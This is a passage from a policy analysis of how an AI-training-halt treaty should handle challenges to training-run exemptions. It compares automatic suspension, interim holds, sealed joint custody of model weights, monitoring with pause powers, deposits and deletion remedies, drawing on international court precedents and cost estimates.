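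Suppose a run on 100,000 chips has not started, its exemption has a 10 per cent chance of being invalid, and an unlawful run would do $600 million of irreparable harm. Letting the run start has an expected cost of $60 million, while a sixty-day stop has an expected cost of $78 million, so the basic rule would let it start.

A one-week stop costs only $10 million, with a 90 per cent chance that the money is wasted. If inspectors can establish within that week whether the exemption is valid, the expected cost is $9 million, far less than either of the other choices. If they would detect only half of invalid exemptions, the expected cost is still only $39 million. If they would learn nothing, it is $69 million, and the run should start at once.

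The value of waiting therefore depends on what inspectors can learn during a pause. In a week without training, they can read the code, examine the data and interview the officials who approved the run. They can't find out how capable the model will become, because there are no new checkpoints to test. Arrow and Fisher assume that knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone builds. If the question can only be answered by more training, it may be better to let the run continue to an agreed point in a secure building.

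A pause can also do irreversible harm, since the developer may lose its lease and patients may miss a treatment. A one-week pause rarely does much harm of this kind, but each further week needs its own justification. A reviewing body that extends a pause should be able to say what it expects to learn in that time.

### Harms without a market price

Some of the most important harms have no obvious dollar value. A model could kill people, shift the military balance between two states or make other parties stop trusting the treaty. Lichtman observes that money could compensate for most of the harms courts call irreparable, but courts cannot tell how much it would take. Posner considers this a modest problem, because an award that is hard to calculate is as likely to be too high as too low.

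That is reasonable for a company with many contracts, whose good and bad luck may even out. It is less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic, because there may be no later cases in which to correct it.

If the threshold is $780 million, the reviewing body can avoid putting an exact price on such harms, because it only has to decide whether the likely harm is clearly larger or clearly smaller. American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the threshold corresponds to no more than 78 deaths. A judge who cannot put a price on a plague may still be able to say whether its plausible expected toll is above or below 78 deaths.

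The same method has to apply to the applicant's side. In the earlier example, a sixty-day delay to a medical model made 2,000 patients miss an improvement in treatment. If the improvement would save one patient in a thousand, two people die because of the delay, a loss of $20 million at the same value per life. That is about five times the $4 million lost on idle chips, and including it raises the threshold at 10 per cent from $38 million to about $220 million.

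Even the threshold doesn't help much with a change in the military balance. Governments disagree about whether such a change is a harm at all, since a loss for one is a gain for another. Judges have no neutral way to choose which harms count, so the treaty itself would have to specify them.

### Runs that finish before the ruling

If a challenge does not suspend the run, the formula is useless when the run ends before the reviewing body can apply it, because there is no longer a run to stop.

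The International Court of Justice took 67 days to reach an interim decision on Finland's request about the Danish bridge, and the special chamber of ITLOS took 57 days to reach one on the oil wells off Ghana. The table shows how much of a training run would be complete after each of these periods if the challenger filed its request on the first day of the run and training proceeded at a steady pace.

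| Run | Length | Done after 57 days | Done after 67 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical run on 5,000 chips | 14 days | All | All |
| EngGPT2 | 40 days | All | All |
| PaLM | 64 days | 89% | All |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 89 days | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 100 days | 57% | 67% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 133 days | 43% | 50% |

Apart from the medical run and EngGPT2, the lengths come from a list by Epoch AI that ends in July 2025. It contains 13 runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft requires a carve-out. Their median length is 90 days. Four of them lasted 57 days or less, and one more lasted no more than 67. About three-quarters of the roughly fifty runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP took 57 days or less.

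International courts are therefore fast enough to interrupt many of the largest runs, but usually only after more than half of the training is done. For the very largest runs, rulings may start to come earlier in training. If the most advanced runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, a typical one would go from 90 days in early 2025 to about 176 days in early 2027, and a ruling after 57 days would come about a third of the way through. Epoch AI expects this growth to reach its economic limit around then. But if a halt set a low ceiling, most disputes would be about much shorter runs.

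The developer also has considerable control over how long a run takes. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model that took about 23 days of initial training, 7 days of further training and 10 days of post-training on at most 512 chips, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. At half their rated speed, 5,000 H100s could do the same amount of computation in about six and a half hours. Using ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time costs roughly the same, as long as the chips still work together efficiently. If a challenge did not suspend the run, a developer who expected one would have a good reason to rent the larger cluster and finish early.

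### Which default costs less

A default rule applies before anyone has examined the individual challenge, so its cost depends on what share of challenges are well founded. Suppose every well-founded challenge concerns a run that would cause $500 million of irreparable harm and would otherwise finish before the ruling. Suspending a run on 100,000 chips costs $1.44 million a day, after subtracting the value of other work the chips do in the meantime. Automatic suspension then costs less than no suspension if the share of challenges that are well founded is above the figure in the last column.

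| Length of review | Cost of suspending a lawful run | Share of well-founded challenges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $10 million | 2% |
| 30 days | $43 million | 8% |
| 60 days | $86 million | 15% |
| 180 days | $259 million | 34% |

The last row probably overstates the cost, because a developer facing a six-month review would try to give up the chips. If the harm were $1 billion, the shares needed would be about half as large.

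There are no statistics on challenges to training runs. The Government Accountability Office upheld 16 per cent of the contract protests it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2024. If the same share of challenges to training runs were well founded, a sixty-day suspension would barely be justified, while a thirty-day suspension clearly would be. The share of well-founded challenges during a halt would depend on how carefully the authority examined applications. Automatic approval when the authority doesn't respond would probably produce many more invalid exemptions than inspection by two rival powers.

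The share of challenges that are well founded would also depend on the rule. If states file 60 challenges and 10 are well founded, the share is 17 per cent, which is enough to justify a sixty-day suspension. If automatic suspension then attracts 40 more challenges from states that only want to delay a rival, the share falls to 10 per cent and the suspension does more harm than it prevents. A thirty-day review would still be worthwhile, and those states would gain less delay by filing.

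A fast review also reduces the harm of letting a run continue during a challenge, if the run is long. If a ruling takes seven days, a ninety-day run is only 8 per cent complete when it arrives. Checkpoints that early are unlikely to be very capable, so either default would usually do little damage. The medical run, however, would already be half finished by then.

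## Conditions for letting a run continue, and what follows if the challenge succeeds

A reviewing body has options between stopping a run for the whole dispute and letting it continue freely. It can pause the run for a few days, allow only part of the work, let the developer finish and then block access to the result, or monitor the run and keep the power to halt it.

### An interim hold

An interim hold is a short automatic stop that begins when a state files a challenge and ends when the reviewing body rules on provisional measures. A limit of 72 hours would give the body time to read the approval file and compare the code on the machines with the code the inspectors approved. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors are already on site for any run above 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to travel. The draft's five-day deadline for explaining disputed conduct would have to be shortened to about a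 day.

The hold keeps the model from becoming more capable before anyone has looked at the challenge. For the medical run on 5,000 H100s, three days of idle chips cost about $1.1 million at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, and a day of restarting adds $350,000. For the run on 100,000 chips, the idle time costs $21 million and the restart $7 million. A developer with its own customers could recover some of this money by running existing models for them, but few outside tenants would want a cluster for three days.

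The treaty needs a rule for what happens when the reviewing body misses its deadline. If the hold simply lapses, the applicant wins because the body was slow. If the hold continues until the body rules, a three-day hold can last three months, much as FERC used tolling orders to extend a thirty-day deadline. A safer rule would let training resume under the strictest conditions the body could have imposed, such as a sealed building and no use of the model.

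Ten allied states could also obtain a month of holds by challenging the same exemption one after another. The treaty should allow one hold per exemption and make later challengers join the existing case, unless they bring new facts, such as a change in the training code.

### Preparing without training

If the challenge arrives before the run starts, the reviewing body can let the developer install chips, load data and test the network, but forbid training. This way, no disputed model exists, and the developer keeps its chips and can start within hours of a favourable ruling. In the medical run, the developer would still pay about $350,000 a day for its 5,000 chips while it waits.

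Preparation is hard to separate from training, because developers test a cluster by training small models on it. The MIRI draft requires no permission below 10²² FLOP, which 5,000 chips running at half their rated speed can perform in 67 minutes. A developer could train about twenty such models a day and use them to find the best settings for the large one. The order should therefore limit the total computation used for all tests.

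Inspectors could enforce the ban by checking that the fast cables between chips stay unplugged. As Scher and colleagues explain, training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Without the cables, the developer can still earn money by running existing models on the chips but can hardly train a large one. After the ruling, it would have to test the reconnected network, which might take another day or two.

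Money spent on preparation also puts pressure on the reviewing body, because each contract the developer signs makes a later refusal look more wasteful. Finland feared this effect when Denmark was about to choose a builder for its bridge.

### Training up to a set level

The body can instead let the developer train up to a fixed amount of computation, such as the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and then wait. The developer avoids a delay if the ruling comes quickly, and experts can learn more about the model by testing a checkpoint than by reading the code during a complete stop.

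The limit is hard to enforce by timing the run, because the chips can work at different speeds. The two-week estimate for the medical run assumes 16-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume in one of their own examples. Inspectors who could only count hours would have to assume 8-bit arithmetic at full speed and stop the run after 28 hours. By then, a developer working at the slower rate would have used only a quarter of its allowance. To let it use the rest, inspectors need to see the code and the machine logs or rerun samples of the work.

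The order should also forbid post-training during the wait, so that the developer can't use the pause to turn the raw checkpoint into a finished product. But the ban makes the tests less informative, because a raw checkpoint may seem less capable than the same model after post-training. If the exemption allows a new training method, the amount of computation used is also a poor guide to what the checkpoint can do, and the limit would have to be much lower.

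### Finishing under joint custody

Joint custody means that neither the applicant nor the inspectors can open the weights alone. The developer completes the run and encrypts the weights, and each side keeps half the key. Inspectors then erase all other copies in the building and guard the encrypted file. Until the ruling, nobody may run, copy or move the model.

The International Court of Justice ordered something similar in 2014. Australia had seized documents and data that Timor-Leste wanted back, and its Attorney-General promised in writing not to read them or let anyone negotiating or litigating against Timor-Leste see them. According to *Provisional Measures* (Collins 2017), a report for the Institut de Droit International, the Court saw no reason to doubt the promise but found that it "does not remove this risk entirely" and ordered Australia to keep the material under seal. A developer's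 promise not to use a valuable model deserves at least as much caution, and encryption with a divided key gives more protection than a seal.

This condition burdens the applicant much less than a stop would. The chips are free for other work as soon as the run ends, so the developer loses only the use of the model between that day and the ruling. A hospital could prepare its clinical trial in the meantime. A developer that needs to test the model can do so inside the building with inspectors present, but the order should limit how many answers the model gives, to prevent distillation.

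Custody of the weights has to begin when training starts, because they sit unencrypted in the memory of thousands of chips throughout the run. The building therefore has to be sealed from the first day, though sealing it does not stop the engineers from learning whether the method works.

The state where a finished model is stored may also be tempted to leave the treaty and seize the building. It would get an encrypted file it cannot read, provided that the other half of the key is abroad and nobody secretly kept a checkpoint. If the state did keep one, other countries would have no warning period, because the training would already be over. Joint custody would therefore be a poor condition for a model that inspectors expect to be dangerous as soon as anyone runs it.

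### Monitoring with a power to pause

The lightest condition is that inspectors monitor the run as it continues and can stop it. This places almost no burden on the applicant unless they stop it.

Under the MIRI draft, this condition would add little for a challenger, because the technical body already has these powers. But that body also granted the exemption, so the condition becomes more useful if the reviewing body can pause the run, or if experts chosen by the challenger may see the results.

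The order should list what triggers a pause. Under Article IV, the technical body already approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, so any other change could be a trigger. Others could be undeclared training data, an outside network connection or a high score on a test of dangerous biology. Without such a list, the two sides would argue about whether a result was worrying while training continued.

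If the challenger's main complaint is that the authority should never have approved the run, monitoring cannot settle it, because the developer may follow the approved plan exactly and still finish a model that the treaty forbids. By the time a pause begins, the checkpoint that caused the alarm also already exists, so monitoring needs a sealed building as much as custody does.

### What inspectors can check today

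The simplest methods are the most reliable. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work are together technically sufficient to keep a monitored data centre within the rules. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building from a single point. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include on-site inspectors, and four include kill-switches. However, they assess only technical feasibility, and the power switch would be on the territory of the applicant's own state.

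| What inspectors need to establish | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | Cut the power and keep watch | Available now |
| The chips run existing models but do not train | Slow cables between chips, with inspectors on site | Available now for 2025 training methods |
| The run matches its declaration | Review the code, rerun samples, measure power | Inspectors can start now; automated methods are still in research |
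| No weights leave over the network | Disconnect the building, or record all traffic | Disconnection is available now; recording devices need development |
| The chips obey limits without inspectors present | Controls built into the chips | Two to five years from 2025, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use |

The automated methods are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements of the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200, including cases where training was hidden among declared work for users. A data centre has thousands of chips, and its owner may try to disguise the signal.

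Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks of network traffic records would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer who misreported one record in a thousand. Their design records what leaves the building but does not directly prevent hidden work inside it, so inspectors enforcing joint custody would still have to make sure that nobody was running the model.

Some other tools may be ready sooner than controls built into chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think all of these checks are feasible in about a year. They wrote about American export controls, but expect the methods to help with international agreements too.

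These conditions apply only to the declared building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that large clusters would very likely be known and monitored under an agreement, but that violators might have small secret data centres. If a checkpoint reached one of these, none of the order's conditions would apply to it.

### Who pays for a mistaken stop

Denmark raised this question in the Great Belt case, in which Finland asked the International Court of Justice to stop work on a bridge. Denmark wanted the Court, if it granted the request, to indicate that Finland "shall undertake to compensate Denmark for any and all losses" from complying, should Finland lose the case. The Court refused Finland's request, so it did not have to decide on compensation.

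Saengkrai and Yüksel write that a state that obeys an interim order and then wins the case may or may not have a remedy, and that the Court has never sanctioned a state for obtaining an order and then losing. They call the issue under-explored and cite work on it by Hugh Thirlway (2021) and Jean-Baptiste Merlin (2023). Saengkrai and Yüksel see the lack of a penalty as one more incentive to ask for orders.

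Domestic courts usually protect the party they stop. An American court may require a bond. In England, Collins explains, everyone who obtains an interim injunction must promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong, and the court may demand a payment or bank guarantee to back the promise. For orders freezing assets, the promise is unlimited by default. The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that being the liquidator of an insolvent company does not automatically entitle a claimant to a limit.

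The old Court of Chancery had no general power to compensate a defendant for an injunction that turned out to be unjustified, as Gee explains in *The undertaking in damages*. This is partly why English courts rely on the party seeking an injunction to promise to pay damages. An international court without an express power to award compensation is in a similar position, and could make its order conditional on the same promise from the challenger.

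Gee also criticises the English practice for leaving out people who are not parties to the case. This gap would be serious in a dispute over a training run, because the parties would be states, while the developer, the chips' owner and the hospital waiting for the model would bear most of the losses. The promise would therefore have to cover at least the developer by name.

In disputes over patents and other intellectual property, an applicant can be held liable under EU law when a court revokes an interim measure or later finds it unjustified, according to the encyclopedia article *Provisional Measures*. Finland holds applicants liable even if they did nothing wrong. In January 2024, the EU Court of Justice accepted the Finnish rule in a case between the drug companies Mylan and Gilead, provided that national courts can adjust the damages to the circumstances (Gowling WLG).

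A halt treaty would need the same flexibility. Ukraine obtained an interim order against Russia's invasion in 2022, but the International Court of Justice later found it lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* recounts. Few people would want Ukraine to compensate Russia. In a dispute over a training run, compensation could start at the net cost of the idle chips. The body could reduce the amount if the challenger had good grounds or misjudged its case because the treaty kept the approval file secret.

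International judges disagree about whether financial guarantees are appropriate in such cases. Judge Greenwood wrote in 2014 that the Court had never required one, and that one would usually be "neither sufficient nor appropriate". In the Johor case in 2003, Judge Lucky of ITLOS had also found no precedent, but thought the time had come to consider a promise to pay damages. In 2013, ITLOS ordered the Netherlands to post a €3.6 million bond for Russia to release the ship *Arctic Sunrise* and the people detained with it. Greenwood's objection is fair for disputes about borders or genocide, but much weaker for idle chips, because they have a market price.

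A reviewing body could also hold money back from the applicant. In an investment dispute between the oil company Perenco and Ecuador, the tribunal had the company pay the disputed sums into an escrow account until it could decide who should have them. If a reviewing body lets hospitals use a disputed medical model before the ruling, the developer's income from the model could go into a similar account.

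### Whether a deposit would shut out poorer states

The main argument for a deposit is that a promise to pay is little use if nobody can enforce it against a state. For a sixty-day stop, a deposit covering only the net cost of idle chips would be about $4 million for the medical run and $86 million for the run on 100,000 chips. Many governments could not risk the larger sum on a case they might lose, although their citizens would be as exposed to a dangerous model as any other country's.

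Rich rivals have the strongest motive to abuse the procedure, but the same deposit would hardly deter them. They may find it worth paying $86 million for a two-month delay that protects their companies' lead. A full deposit would thus exclude the states with the weakest motive for abuse.

One solution is to require no deposit for the interim hold and to set later deposits according to a state's ability to pay, with a common fund covering the rest. Suppose authorities grant 100 exemptions a year for runs the size of the medical one, and ten of these runs suffer an unjustified three-day hold. The idle chips would cost about $11 million in total. Applicants could cover this with a fee of $110,000 per exemption, around 2 per cent of the cost of training such a model. Losing the right to an automatic hold for a year would probably deter rich states from repeatedly filing weak challenges better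 than a financial penalty would.

### What follows a successful challenge

If the exemption proves invalid, the developer should not keep what the run produced. Inspectors would use the storage logs to list every copy, watch the developer erase the weights, checkpoints and any models trained on the disputed model's answers, and have the drives destroyed. They cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so how far the deletion can be trusted depends on the controls during the run.

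Deletion should wait while the applicant can still appeal, because the developer cannot undo it and joint custody can continue for a few more weeks with little burden.

The remedy should also depend on what was wrong with the exemption. If the developer misdescribed the run, the model should be deleted even if it seems harmless, because otherwise developers would gain by lying. If the authority forgot a required inspection, it could decide the application again within a short deadline while the weights stay sealed, but it would have to decide as if the run had never happened. Deleting the medical model and training it again after a valid approval would take about $5 million and two weeks, which is tolerable. Repeating a run on 100,000 chips could cost hundreds of millions of dollars without making anyone safer.

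A ban on using the results should cover the model's answers, test results and training settings as well as its weights, and any application to a medical regulator that relies on them. Engineers will remember what worked, but under the MIRI draft the technical body could keep a method off its list of approved techniques if developers learned it from an unlawful run. Inspectors could then check the code of later runs for that method.

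Finally, money the developer has already spent should not count in its favour. The International Court of Justice told Denmark that nothing it did during the case could improve its legal position, and a treaty should apply the same rule to the decision on deleting the model and to any new application. If the authority alone caused the mistake, the developer has a reasonable claim to its wasted costs, but the authority should compensate it in money rather than by letting it keep the model.

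### One dispute under three rules

Suppose the medical run starts on day 0 and a state challenges the exemption at the end of day 2. A fast reviewing body rules on provisional measures on day 5 and on the exemption itself on day 30.

Under automatic suspension, the run stops on day 2 and waits for the final ruling. Without suspension, the run continues, and on day 5 the body finds too little evidence of harm to stop it. Under the combined rule, an interim hold stops the run on day 2. On day 5 the body lets the developer train up to 10²⁴ FLOP in a sealed building. The run reaches that limit late on day 7, and experts test the checkpoint. On day 10 the body allows the developer to finish under joint custody.

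| Day | Event | Automatic suspension | No suspension | Hold, then conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Challenge | 14% done, stops | 14% done | 14% done, stops |
| 5 | Interim ruling | 14% | 36% | 14%, resumes |
| 10 | Ruling on the checkpoint | 14% | 71% | 33%, resumes |
| 14 | Original end date | 14% | Finished, in use | 62% |
| 30 | Final ruling | 14% | In use for 16 days | Finished on day 19, sealed since |
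| | Model available if the exemption is valid | Day 42 | Day 14 | Day 30 |
| | Gross cost of idle chips | $9.9 million | None | $1.9 million |

If the exemption is invalid, automatic suspension leaves the least to undo, since the run has produced only a checkpoint with less than half the computation the treaty's ceiling allows. The combined rule leaves a finished model that nobody has used outside supervised tests. Without suspension, inspectors have to trace sixteen days of the model's use and copying. Even the fast interim ruling on day 5 comes about eight hours after the run has passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

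If the exemption is valid, the combined rule delays the model by sixteen days and automatic suspension delays it by twenty-eight. The difference grows if the final ruling takes longer. If the ruling comes on day 90, automatic suspension leaves the chips idle for 88 days, at a gross cost of $31 million if the developer keeps them. Under the combined rule, the cost of idle chips stays at $1.9 million, but the model remains sealed until day 90.

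The example depends on a reviewing body much faster than any existing international court. In the Great Belt case, Denmark filed its written reply 36 days after Finland's request, and the hearings began three days later.

Whether a challenge can stop the run also depends on the size of the cluster. On 50,000 chips, the same run would take about 34 hours and end before the challenge on day 2, so none of the three rules would stop it. To prevent this, the authority would have to publish each exemption and make the developer wait a few days before training.
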